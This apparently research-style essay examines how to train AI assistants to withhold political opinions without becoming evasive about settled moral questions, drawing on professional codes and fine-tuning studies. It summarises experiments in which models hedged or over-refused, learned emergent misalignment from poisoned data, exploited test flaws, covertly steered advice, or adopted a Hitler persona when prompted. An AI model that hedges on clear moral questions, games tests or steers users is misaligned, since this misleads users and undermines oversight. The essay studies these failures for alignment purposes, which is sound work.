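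In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, an AI classifier put 40% of the answers in a small validation sample in the "no verdict" category, whereas human readers put 15% to 19% there. If a grader wrongly counts a share *f* of verdicts as abstentions and misses a share *g* of real abstentions, the measured change is

measured *D(k)* = (1 − *f* − *g*) × true *D(k)*

If people found 17% abstentions and the grader found 40% without missing any, *f* would be about 0.28, and a true rise of 20 points would look like 14. These errors would cancel out of the spillover ratio if they were equally common at every step and in every copy. But the grader might make more of them on a copy that has learned a cautious tone. People should therefore grade a sample from each copy and step without knowing which copy wrote it.

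### Questions that force a choice

The form of the question can hide abstention almost completely. In the same study, 21% of models' answers counted as having no verdict when they received a moral dilemma with no instructions, compared with at most 2% in the two formats that asked for a label and an explanation. The classifier tends to overcount, which probably inflates the 21%, but the gap is still large. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests political values through role-play, likewise found that models rarely took a stance on bare statements but did so more in later stages of a scenario.

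The main test should therefore ask open questions in ordinary language. If a copy gives no verdict, a follow-up can ask for a direct answer. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its first answers, but when users pressed it a second time, it took a position with 56% of strong liberals. If a copy gives a verdict only after mild pressure, that suggests training changed its willingness to volunteer its judgment more than the judgment itself.

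A forced choice is still useful as a separate check on that judgment, but a simple yes-or-no question can distort it. When Huang asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, whether it approved of an action and separately whether it opposed it, the model tended to answer "no" to both. Training on polite refusals could plausibly strengthen such a habit. Researchers should therefore ask both "Is this wrong?" and "Is this acceptable?", then combine the results:

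judgment = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = *p*₊ − *p*₋

Here *p*₊ is how often the model condemns the act when that requires a "yes", and *p*₋ is how often it does so when that requires a "no". If a copy condemns the cheat 70% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second, its judgment score is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it has a pull of 0.2 towards "no". Asking only the first question would understate the copy's tendency to condemn cheating.

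### Lists that lean

An answer can present both sides, give no verdict and still favour one of them. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, studied this in eight models' answers to 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They call the emphasis that an answer gives to each argument its salience. They measured which arguments the models included, which they kept when answers had to be short, and how much space each one received:

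*λ(a)* = words spent on argument *a* / total words in the answer

When a phrase served two arguments, half of its words were counted toward each. On all three measures, every model gave more emphasis to libertarian arguments on social questions and to left-wing arguments on economic ones. On social questions, 62.5% of their answers opened with a libertarian argument.

This affects the balanced-answer copy first. If its training replies lean to one side, the copy may learn a political position as well as reticence, so researchers should measure that lean and correct it before training.

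Measuring salience could also reveal damage that counting verdicts would miss. Suppose two copies answer the question about the blind customer with a list. One spends 60% of its words on why cheating is wrong and 15% on possible excuses, a lean of 45 points. The other spends 40% on each. Both have abstained, but only the first makes it fairly clear what is wrong with cheating. If political training moved answers from the first kind to the second, *D(5)* would stay at zero while users got worse moral guidance. Measuring salience here takes extra work, because Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used an existing set of arguments for each topic, and nobody has compiled one for cheating blind customers.

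### Wording and language

A question's distance from politics may also depend on the language a user asks it in. *Clash of Languages* had 11 models write about 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote passages in favour, against and neutral for each topic in each language, and the study measured where the neutral ones fell between the two sides. Factors involving language explained 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and factors involving the model explained 12%.

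No language shifted the models' lean in the same direction on every topic. The effect came almost entirely from particular combinations of language and topic, and was strongest for democracy and weakest for renewable energy. A question that sounds partisan in English might therefore sound less so in Thai, even if the translation is accurate. The study measured which way passages leaned, not whether the models withheld a verdict. It also used only one translation of each phrase, so some of the differences may come from the translators' word choices.

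These systematic differences made up only 12% of the variation. The other 88% was between passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, from differently worded prompts. The proportion stayed the same when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' output. Asking one question about the blind customer 685 times would therefore precisely measure the responses to that wording, but a different wording might give another result.

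In every language, the model also hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it, by an average of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers to "Is it wrong to cheat?" and "Is it acceptable to cheat?" might differ in a similar way, so every step of the ladder should contain the same mix of the two forms.

To test the effect of language, researchers could train the copies only in English, then run the whole ladder in several languages and calculate the spillover ratio for each. Local readers would decide which step each question belongs to. If a copy became reticent about elections in both English and Thai but hedged about the blind customer only in English, a general change of character would be a poor explanation, because a timid character should hedge about the customer in Thai too.

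## How human professions limit their political silence

Judges, civil servants, doctors and teachers keep their politics out of much of their work. If that habit made people reluctant to judge anything, the effect should be visible in these professions. For example, a magistrate who had avoided party politics for thirty years might struggle to call a swindler dishonest. Professional codes show how people who wanted political silence tried to keep it from extending to other judgments. They can't settle whether it does extend to them, because they contain rules for members' behavior rather than evidence of it.

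### What the codes forbid and what they require

Federal judges in the United States follow a code of conduct published in U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*. The Hatch Act, a 1939 law, covers most other federal employees. The UK government's *The Civil Service code* applies to its officials, and the American Medical Association's *Political Communications*, an opinion in its code of ethics, applies to American doctors. For universities, the best-known text is the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967), written by a faculty committee under the law professor Harry Kalven.

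| Who | What they withhold | When | Why | What they must still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal judge | Endorsements, donations and other political activity | Always | Public confidence in the courts | Decide cases, and act on reliable signs of misconduct |
| US federal employee | Activity for or against a party or candidate | On duty, in federal buildings, in uniform or in official vehicles | Even-handed administration, and protection from political bosses | Disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption |
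| UK civil servant | Party preference, in advice and in action | In official work, with further limits for some outside it | Future ministers must be able to trust them | Present inconvenient facts, and report evidence of crime |
| US doctor | Personal political views, unless the setting suits them | With patients and their families | The patient's vulnerability and the doctor's power | Be honest, and seek change in laws that harm patients |
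| University | Collective opinions on political and social issues | Nearly always | It cannot take sides without constraining members who disagree | Oppose threats to free inquiry, and host debate |

Every row pairs a duty to stay silent with a duty to speak or act. A British official who privately supports the opposition must keep that preference out of advice to ministers. Under the code, the same official should report evidence that a colleague takes bribes to the police or another authority. The code also forbids officials to frustrate a policy by not taking the action it requires, so they can't present inaction as neutrality. *Basic obligation of public service* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, similarly requires American officials to report fraud.

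Judges have the strictest rule on politics. On duty or off, they may not endorse a candidate or even buy a ticket to a political party's dinner. Yet their daily work is giving verdicts, and their code lets them write, lecture and teach on legal and other subjects. After reasonable inquiry, they may also oppose the persecution of lawyers and judges anywhere in the world.

The commentary on the judges' code says that acting on reliable information about misconduct promotes public confidence in the courts. Protecting that confidence is also a general reason for judges' restraint. A judge would damage it by endorsing a senator or by ignoring a colleague's harassment of staff. The reason for judges' silence therefore helps set the limits of that silence. Anthropic's trait about informing people has no such limit.

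Judges' caution extends somewhat beyond elections. Judicature's *When May Judges Speak?* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 advisory opinion that allows judges a "measured defense" of colleagues under illegitimate attack. But the opinion warns that merely addressing some very controversial topics might look partisan, and it urges particular care on subjects far from the law. A careful judge might stay out of a public argument about smacking children for that reason, but would have no reason to hold back about the blind customer.

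The Hatch Act covers much less, little more than step 0 on the seven-step ladder from elections to judgments of quality. Regulations define political activity as activity directed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan group or a candidate for partisan office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hatch Act Restrictions on Federal Employees’ Political Activities in the Digital Age*. The Office of Special Counsel's poster *The Hatch Act* lists "express opinions about political issues" among the things most employees may do, and adds the condition "while not at work" only for opinions about partisan groups and candidates.

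The rule was once broader. From 1907, most career employees could not take an active part in campaigns, even in their free time. Congress relaxed the ban in 1993, when better protection against pressure from superiors had made such a broad restriction seem unnecessary. More recently, the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the law, dropped a year-round ban on campaign items at work that it had imposed in 2024. The office said the ban had confused employees and was difficult to enforce, according to FEDweek's *Prior Policy on Hatch Act and Workplace Items Caused Confusion, OSC Says*. Employees may now wear a candidate's hat at work after Election Day if the candidate is no longer running.

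Doctors should not start political conversations during a consultation, or talk politics with people under emotional strain from serious medical circumstances, because someone who is ill may depend on the doctor and find it hard to object. Outside the consulting room, the American Medical Association's *Political Action by Physicians* (2022) gives doctors an ethical responsibility to seek change in laws that harm patients. The association's code also directs doctors to oppose torture and never take part in it, even though American politicians have fought over interrogation methods.

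Some politically sensitive information also belongs in a medical consultation. The American Medical Association's *Patients and politics* quotes an argument that clinicians need to tell patients about changes in insurance coverage because coverage and care are so closely connected. Political reticence, as defined for assistants, likewise allows them to inform people.

The Kalven Report has the widest rule, but it applies only to the university as an institution and leaves professors and students free to say what they like. Its committee found a "heavy presumption" against collective opinions on political and social issues, however compelling the values involved. It made an exception for threats to free inquiry, and it allowed that investments and other corporate acts might conflict so badly with "paramount social values" that the university should weigh the consequences. One member, the economist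 George Stigler, objected to the second exception. He wanted the university to conduct its affairs honourably but never to use them to promote moral or political values.

This kind of rule can keep an institution quiet on morally easy questions, because its presumption of silence depends mainly on who is speaking and gives little weight to how clear the moral answer is. Students later asked the university to sell its holdings in companies doing business in Sudan, to pressure a government carrying out genocide in Darfur. Kalven, a son of the committee's chairman, wrote in the student newspaper that the report provided the framework for that debate. People could agree that the genocide was wrong and still oppose the students, because the dispute was about whether a university should act on it.

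### Teachers and their opinions

Teachers have to discuss politics without campaigning, so their position is closer to an assistant's. In *The Political Classroom*, Hess and McAvoy call this the "political education paradox" because schools owe students a nonpartisan education but must also prepare them for a highly partisan world.

In *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, McAvoy (2017) reports that, in their study of high school classes, 79% of 518 students agreed that it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions on the issues in class. Students who favoured sharing still felt strongly that teachers should not preach. About half of the 35 teachers surveyed worried that sharing a view would influence students.

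McAvoy distinguishes sharing a view, which means presenting it as one among many, from advocating it, which means trying to persuade. A teacher can also impose a view. In one of McAvoy's examples, an economics teacher remarks that every indicator improved under President Obama and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they are talking about. The students get no data and no chance to argue. Hess and McAvoy call such slips "political seepage". Earlier research cited by McAvoy found that teachers who made them typically didn't remember doing so and thought they kept their views private.

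A better example of reticence is a teacher who spends two weeks on the Second Amendment, covering court rulings, statistics and arguments on both sides. When a student asks what the teacher thinks about banning assault rifles, the teacher replies "That's for you to decide" and asks someone from each side to make the best case for the view they oppose. McAvoy thinks the teacher could also have answered honestly, because students who have done that much work are unlikely to adopt an opinion just because a teacher holds it. The study offers some support for this, since students in classes with a lot of discussion were less keen to hear the teacher's opinions than students in classes that were mostly lectures.

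This restraint does not cover every moral question. McAvoy argues that public schools may teach against racism and sexism because those views undermine political equality. McAvoy draws on the political theorist Amy Gutmann, who holds that schools may cultivate honesty, religious toleration and mutual respect even when those traits are politically controversial. A teacher who corrects a Holocaust denier is fixing a factual mistake, not sharing a political opinion. The teachers in the study also openly urged students to vote. A teacher who follows this model can keep their vote private and still tell a class that cheating a blind customer is wrong.

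### When is a question open?

A teacher has to decide whether a question is open, meaning that more than one answer deserves a fair hearing, before withholding a view on it. In 2008 the philosopher Michael Hand defended what he calls the epistemic criterion, under which teachers should present a question as open only if people can reasonably hold contrary views on it. He argues that if schools exist to help students think rationally, presenting a bad argument as a respectable option works against that purpose, however many people accept the argument.

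In Phi Delta Kappan, Wayne Journell compares this with three alternatives. The table applies all four to the blind customer and to a question on which public opinion is more divided.

| Criterion | A question is open if... | Is it wrong to cheat a blind customer? | Is homosexuality wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | People disagree about it | Open, once a single shopkeeper defends it | Open |
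| Epistemic (Hand) | Reasonable people can hold contrary views | Settled | Settled, in Hand's view |
| Political (Gutmann) | Society's shared values and laws don't decide it | Settled | Open wherever those values leave it undecided |
| Politically authentic (Hess and McAvoy) | It appears on ballots or legislatures debate it | Settled | Depends on current politics |

The behavioural criterion, under which any disagreement makes a question open, gives the wrong answer in an easy case. It would count the Holocaust as controversial because some people deny it, a problem that Petrovic (2016) discusses. A model that had learned this criterion would hedge about nearly everything, since any moral claim is disputed by someone on the internet.

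The other three give the same answer about the blind customer but differ on homosexuality. As Petrovic notes, Hand argues that there are no reasonable arguments against homosexuality, so a teacher should not present its morality as an open question. The political criterion is more permissive and would allow a student to defend turning away same-sex couples on religious grounds, because, as Journell observes, American society has settled that a business may not turn customers away for their race but has not settled the question for same-sex couples.

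Hand's criterion is close to a test of moral difficulty, while the politically authentic criterion is a test of political salience. A developer who wants an assistant to be frank about everything except party conflict needs something like the politically authentic criterion. If the developer wants frankness wherever the arguments are clearly one-sided, they need Hand's criterion and must accept verdicts that many voters regard as partisan. Someone also has to decide which arguments are reasonable, and that judgment is often disputed.

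Philosophers of education disagree on the matter. Warnick and Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, ask for more flexibility and for "soft-directive" teaching. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, keeps Hand's criterion for what he calls momentous propositions but rejects two of Hand's main arguments for it. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, opposes limiting the criterion to claims that politically reasonable citizens could accept. He thinks this limit leads either to absurd results or to self-contradiction. Hand (2025), in *Revisited*, surveys the objections and still defends his position.

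Relying on consensus to decide which questions are settled is risky, because consensus changes. An assistant that followed public opinion in 1944 would have defended the imprisonment of Japanese Americans, an example Journell borrows from Hess. When President Roosevelt ordered the imprisonment during the Second World War, most Americans thought he was right, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. Decades later the question became open, and by 1988, when Congress paid reparations, it had been settled again with the opposite answer.

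How a teacher should treat an issue can also depend on the subject they teach. The evidence that humans are warming the planet is overwhelming, but politicians still dispute it. Journell would accept a science teacher who treats this as settled and a civics teacher who has students debate it while examining the evidence politicians use. Even on an open question, teachers should correct false claims. In 2020, people could reasonably disagree about how long to keep businesses closed during the pandemic, but a student who argued that COVID-19 was no worse than flu was wrong.

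### False balance in journalism

Journalism provides the best-known case of a neutrality norm that spread too far. Reporters covering an election present each side and keep their own preference out of the story. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. In a sample of 636 articles, about 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. Another 35% presented both but stressed the human contribution. Climate scientists had by then widely accepted that humans contribute to warming.

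Individual articles could look fair, but reporters erred by presenting a question as a two-sided dispute when the evidence favoured one answer. An assistant makes the same error when it lists perspectives on cheating the blind customer. The norm covered how to report a disagreement but not how to check whether it was serious.

The study can't establish that political neutrality caused the problem. Industry groups were promoting sceptical experts at the time, and many reporters had little scientific training. Global warming was also becoming a partisan issue, so a reaction to its political prominence explains the result at least as well as a general reluctance to commit. In a follow-up covering 2003 to 2006, Maxwell Boykoff found that American newspapers had moved much closer to the scientific consensus by the end of the period. The habit was evidently reversible, even though the papers still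 covered elections as neutrally as before.

The press critic Jay Rosen calls the attitude behind such coverage the "view from nowhere", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Journalists who adopt it place themselves between two sides and ask the public to trust them because they have no view of their own. Rosen sees this partly as a defence against accusations of bias. He would rather reporters state their viewpoint and then show their evidence.

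Rosen's complaint supports the earlier distinction between "I don't share opinions on this" and "I have no opinions". A reporter whose authority depends on having no views risks losing it with every plain judgment, even a correct one.

### Does the silence spread in people?

There is little evidence on this. The most direct example is an observation from Journell's work training teachers. He asks them about two false beliefs, that the Earth is flat and that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Nearly all quickly agree that the shape of the Earth is settled. But they waver over whether to entertain the claim about Obama, even though they don't think it is valid, because they worry about students and parents who strongly believe it.

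The two claims are about equally wrong, but the teachers hesitate only over the one with a political following. Their reticence about politics seems to have spread to a factual question that is politically charged. However, the report is informal and concerns facts rather than morals. Fear of angry parents would also explain the hesitation without any change in the teachers' character.

Surveys suggest that teachers avoid politics more than their rules require. Among teachers who did not plan to address the 2024 presidential election in class, only 6% cited instructions from administrators or supervisors, and 5% cited a school or district rule against it (Education Week, 2024). *Walking a Fine Line* (Woo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2022) reports that 40% of teachers and 48% of principals surveyed in January 2022 considered the intrusion of politics into their work a source of stress. Teachers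 under that kind of pressure may well avoid political topics they are allowed to discuss.

But elections are political, so this extra silence stays close to its original subject. Teachers apparently still teach lessons that involve values. In a later RAND survey, 90% said they taught social and emotional learning, which includes empathy and handling conflict, and 80% said they taught stories or histories about people of colour. Neither figure measures whether teachers give moral judgments, and neither survey compares teachers with similar people who have no duty to be neutral.

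Officials are no better studied. According to the Institute for Government, the British government's annual staff survey has three questions about the Civil Service Code, covering whether staff know it and whether they trust their department to handle a complaint. The answers could show whether officials feel able to report wrongdoing, but not whether years of impartiality have made them slower to recognise it or call it wrong.

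A proper test would follow people who join the civil service and similar people who join private firms, and ask both groups for verdicts on settled moral questions at the start and again after ten years. There seems to be no such study. Comparing officials with everyone else would mislead, because cautious people may be more likely to choose a cautious job. The professions show only that one person can withhold political opinions and still make moral judgments, as judges do when they keep their politics private for whole careers and condemn fraud as part of their work.

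### Where the comparison with assistants fails

A professional's political silence ends outside work. Federal employees keep the right to express opinions on candidates, and U.S. Code provisions on political participation even encourage them to use their political rights. McAvoy describes teachers as changing from citizens into teachers at some point between leaving home and the first lesson. An AI assistant has no time off duty, so it has to learn in some other way whatever people learn from switching between the two roles about which rules belong to the job and which are their own.

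A professional's private life isn't completely separate from the role, though. Standley (2025), in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, notes that most people think educators may believe what they like in private, but that many would still find racist or homophobic beliefs unacceptable in a teacher. Society expects professionals to withhold political opinions only in their role, but to meet moral standards in private too. A developer would want roughly the same division in an AI assistant, but an assistant's role is much harder to separate from its whole character.

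Professionals also learn these rules as adults, after their character has formed. A new judge has had decades to learn that cheating is wrong before having to follow the judicial code. An employee who breaks the Hatch Act can be fired or fined up to $1,000, which gives them a reason to comply without changing their beliefs. In this respect, a professional code is more like a system prompt than like fine-tuning, which changes the same weights that produce the model's moral answers. People's ability to follow such a code without becoming evasive is therefore only weak evidence that a model can be trained to withhold political opinions without side effects.

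A professional also differs from an assistant in usually having one role at a time. A doctor keeps quiet about politics because the person in the room is a patient. In one conversation, an assistant may help someone with a civics essay, a medical letter and a quarrel between neighbours. The professional rules for those situations differ, as they do for Journell's science and civics teachers. A single rule that was safe for every role would have to combine the restrictions of all of them, and could require much more silence than any one profession does.

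People can also explain their rule and argue about it. A judge can tell a dinner guest that the code forbids endorsements, and can ask a committee whether a planned speech is acceptable. A British official who cannot accept an instruction may complain, and must resign if still unable to carry it out. An assistant can also give a reason for its silence, but the steering experiments on refusals showed that the stated reason need not be the actual cause.

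The case for political reticence is stronger for an assistant because it talks to so many people. A teacher has perhaps thirty students, who will hear different opinions from other teachers. McAvoy considers a teacher who wears a Clinton campaign button to school, and finds it more acceptable where colleagues wear a variety of buttons. If every teacher wore the same one, the school would seem to be taking a side and crowding out other views. A widely used assistant that favoured one party would be in the same position as that school, but would reach far more people. This argument gives no reason for silence about the blind customer, because teachers who all say that cheating is wrong aren't crowding out anything their students need to hear.

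## Training data that keeps reticence on political topics

To try to keep political reticence from spreading, developers can change the training examples, the instructions that accompany them, the answers they reward, or the model's activations during training. Researchers have tried three of the designs below on political answers: rewards for symmetry, a standard based on approval from both sides, and labels that describe the grader. They have tested inoculation prompting, persona vectors, and the methods most similar to contrast pairs only on other traits, such as malice and flattery. The case for traits with stated limits and for truthful wording is mostly theoretical. None of these studies measured whether a politically reticent model still judges settled moral questions.

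### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair puts a partisan question beside a settled moral question with similar wording. The training reply withholds a view on the partisan question and gives a verdict on the moral one. A model that withheld judgment on everything would get half of every pair wrong, so it has to learn the difference. Here are three pairs:

| Partisan question and reply | Settled question and reply |
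|---|---|
| "Should the government take more money from the rich?" "I don't share a view on this. Supporters point to inequality and public services, opponents to growth and property rights." | "Should a carer take money from a patient's purse?" "No, that is theft. The patient depends on the carer, which makes it worse, and a small sum is no excuse." |
| "Is it wrong to vote for a party that wants to close the border?" "I don't share a view on how to vote. Supporters of closing it stress order and wages, opponents refuge and labour." | "Is it wrong to give the other party's voters a false polling date?" "Yes. It cheats people out of their vote, and it would be just as wrong if their party did it." |
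| "Who was right about the health bill, the Democrats or the Republicans?" "I don't take sides between parties. Democrats stressed coverage, Republicans stressed cost, and I can explain either case." | "Who was right about the missing cash, the clerk who reported it or the manager who took it?" "The clerk. The manager stole it, and someone else might have taken the blame." |

In the second pair, both questions mention voters and parties, so the model can't distinguish them by vocabulary alone. The case of the blind customer is deliberately left out because developers need some settled questions that weren't in the model's training data.

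In the closest experiment, reported in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

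This is a hidden failure for someone trying to remove malice, but it is partly useful for political reticence, because the developer wants that behaviour to depend on the topic. The harmless recipes did keep the malice out of unrelated conversations, but it spread from fish recipes to anything about the sea. Harmless fish recipes might have prevented that spread, but the data contained none. A model trained on contrast pairs might similarly condemn the thieving carer but hedge about the false polling date. Settled questions in political vocabulary would serve the same purpose as harmless fish recipes, so a good set of pairs should include many of them.

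The replies in each pair should also have similar lengths. If every political reply ran to three paragraphs and every moral verdict to one line, a model could learn to hedge whenever it writes at length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from emergent misalignment after training on only a few good examples. The apparent recovery was largely an effect of response length, and after the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

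No one knows how many pairs a developer needs. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, one moral verdict cancelled about 41 withheld opinions, but the real ratio could be very different.

### Traits that state their limits

In character training, developers can put the boundary into the written trait. Of Anthropic's seven published traits, the one about informing people was the most open-ended, because it told the model not to challenge existing beliefs on any topic. A bounded version might read:

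> When people ask about parties, candidates or policies the parties disagree about, I explain the main positions fairly and keep my own preference to myself. People of every party use me, and I talk to too many of them to campaign for anyone. This rule covers only party politics. If someone asks me whether it is wrong to cheat, steal or humiliate people, I tell them.

This version names the topic, gives a reason for the reticence and describes the opposite behaviour outside it. The reason helps the assistant handle cases that the trait doesn't list. For example, the fact that an assistant talks to millions of voters is a reason for it not to campaign, but doesn't justify vagueness about whether short-changing a blind customer is wrong.

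There is some evidence that a model can learn to limit a behavior to certain situations from a description of that behavior. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes in code about what kind of data to expect) only when it was being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was under evaluation. However, "under evaluation" is a simpler condition than "policies that the parties are fighting over", which changes from year to year and may have changed since the model's training data ended.

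A bounded trait also fails if trainers apply it carelessly, for example by rewarding balanced answers to moral questions about neighbours and shopkeepers. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the original trait and another on the bounded one, using the public character-training method of Maiya and colleagues, with the same questions for both.

### Truthful wording

An easier change is to replace "I have no views" with "I don't share a view on this" throughout the training replies. The persona account and the false-fact experiments in *Knowingly Wrong* both give reasons to avoid training the assistant to deny having views.

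Tests have found consistent political preferences in models, which casts doubt on an assistant's claim to have none. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes a test in which models chose repeatedly between pairs of US policy proposals, from a set of 136. The researchers placed the models' preferences on the same scale as those of politicians, which ran from Democrats on the negative side, with Joe Biden at −9.4, to Donald Trump at +9.7. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 −5.0 and Grok 4.3 +3.0. A language model simulated the politicians' positions, and a forced choice is weaker than a considered opinion, but the consistency of the preferences still counts against the claim. The subtitle of *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) goes further, stating that models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions.

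"I don't share a view on this" is true whether or not the model has a view. But it invites the user to ask what the view is, so the training data needs a second reply that gives the reason and still declines to answer. Truthful wording also gives the model no example of a verdict, so it would do little to prevent the model from learning to withhold verdicts in general, which is an easy rule to learn.

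### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting trains a model on examples that include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour in the examples, the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Two teams arrived at the idea at about the same time and published papers with the same main title.

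In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on a toy problem, training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but often still used capitals.

They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. This removed most of the broad misalignment in all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. One dataset contained only harmless, odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which makes it the closest of the three to political reticence, also harmless in itself. The content of the instruction mattered, since a similar-looking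 one that did not mention errors in the code did not help with the insecure-code data.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting on four other problems: code written only to pass a given test, restaurant ratings based on a misleading cue, agreement with users' wrong sums, and abusive replies on Reddit. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four, with little loss of the skill being taught. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better during training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no instruction brought out the behaviour beforehand, so this way of choosing an instruction failed.

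Both studies used supervised fine-tuning. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), later researchers extended the method to reinforcement learning, including in a commercial developer's training. In that developer's training, telling the model that it was acceptable to exploit flaws in its tests removed the broad misalignment, even though the model still learned to exploit the flaws.

For politics, a developer might begin each partisan training example with "You are serving as a neutral moderator". Declining to pick a party would then reflect that role. But in the Spanish experiment the model dropped exactly what the instruction described, so a model trained this way might start endorsing candidates once the moderator instruction was removed.

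Keeping the moderator instruction in the deployed system prompt would keep the model reticent, but it would probably also bring back any moral hedging the model had learned alongside. It seems better to train with an instruction that describes the unwanted broad habit, such as "You never pass judgment on anything". The misalignment results support this, because an instruction about general malice removed the general malice and left the narrow behaviour in place. Following Wichers and colleagues, the developer could try several such instructions on the model before training and pick the one that makes it hedge most about theft and cheating.

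The main drawback of inoculation is that the behaviour can come back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked questions in the same format as the training data, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. But when the researchers put that instruction back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often led the models to call themselves Hitler.

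They also retested training on insecure code written for an educational purpose, which had seemed to cause almost no misalignment. With GPT-4.1, this held for ordinary questions, but 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the question was presented as material for a class. A good reason for a behaviour therefore limits where the behaviour spreads but doesn't entirely prevent it from spreading.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found that misaligned behaviour leaked out when an invented marker word replaced the ordinary instruction, often even when the prompt negated the marker. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to revive the behaviour if it puts the model into an internal state like the one it was in during inoculated training. Similarity of internal states predicted this better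 than similarity of wording. The study covered only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it suggests a way for developers to search for risky prompts.

Such prompts would be common for a politically reticent assistant. A school might deploy it as "a fair-minded discussion leader", and Anthropic's own system prompt includes an instruction to give multiple perspectives where consensus is lacking. Either prompt might bring back a habit of never judging, so developers should measure how often the assistant gives moral verdicts under several system prompts and with no system prompt.

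Having the model write its own training replies may reduce the problem. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the original instruction brought back misalignment in 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers after it trained on its own replies, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's. Similar instructions no longer brought back misalignment when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own replies. The approach didn't help Qwen3-32B.

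### Rewarding symmetry

A developer can also teach a model to treat both sides alike without teaching it to stay silent. Political Consistency Training, the method in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, does this with two graders. The first compares an answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and scores it from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. This grader alone would encourage hedging, so the second rewards substantive help and penalises refusals and heavy hedging.

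Each grader has its own set of about 500 training prompts. On the prompts about framing, the reward multiplies balance by a second helpfulness score:

reward = *r*(balance) × *r*(helpfulness)

In a hypothetical example, an evasive answer scores 1 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a full answer with a slight slant scores 0.8 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives the evasive answer a reward of 0.1 and the full answer a reward of 0.8, which is eight times as much. Adding them would give 1.1 and 1.8, so the full answer's reward would be only about 1.6 times as much.

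The researchers tested the method on 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked for the case for and against each topic in a pair, then scored how consistently the model framed the two and how helpful it was.

| Model | Consistent framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after the training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
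| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's even-handedness prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The system prompt made Claude more balanced but less helpful by about the same amount, while the training made Qwen more balanced and more helpful. On Anthropic's Paired Prompts, Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero.

This should lower the risk of moral hedging, because a model that isn't trained to stay silent on politics is less likely to stay silent on moral questions. But the method teaches a model to argue either side on request, which is different from withholding its own view. A developer who wants political reticence would still have to train for it, preferably with contrast pairs. The researchers expect their training to leave consensus positions unchanged, though they did not test this on questions like the blind customer's.

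One of their results does concern moral judgment outside the training task. They inferred how much the model valued lives in different groups from its choices between outcomes that affected different numbers of people. Before training, its valuations of non-white groups differed from its valuation of white people by a typical factor of about 38 (an average of 1.58 on a log10 scale). Afterwards the factor was about 3. Political training had changed a moral preference, in this case for the better. Race is also a political subject, so the change was close to the training topic, but it is a reason to test moral answers after any political training.

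### Rewarding approval from both sides

The balanced-approval standard replaces graders' opinions about neutrality with the reactions of people who disagree. Stray and colleagues tested it as a way to evaluate answers, and nobody in their study trained a model on it. These are the average approval scores, from 0 to 1, for four kinds of answer by GPT-5.4:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
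|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

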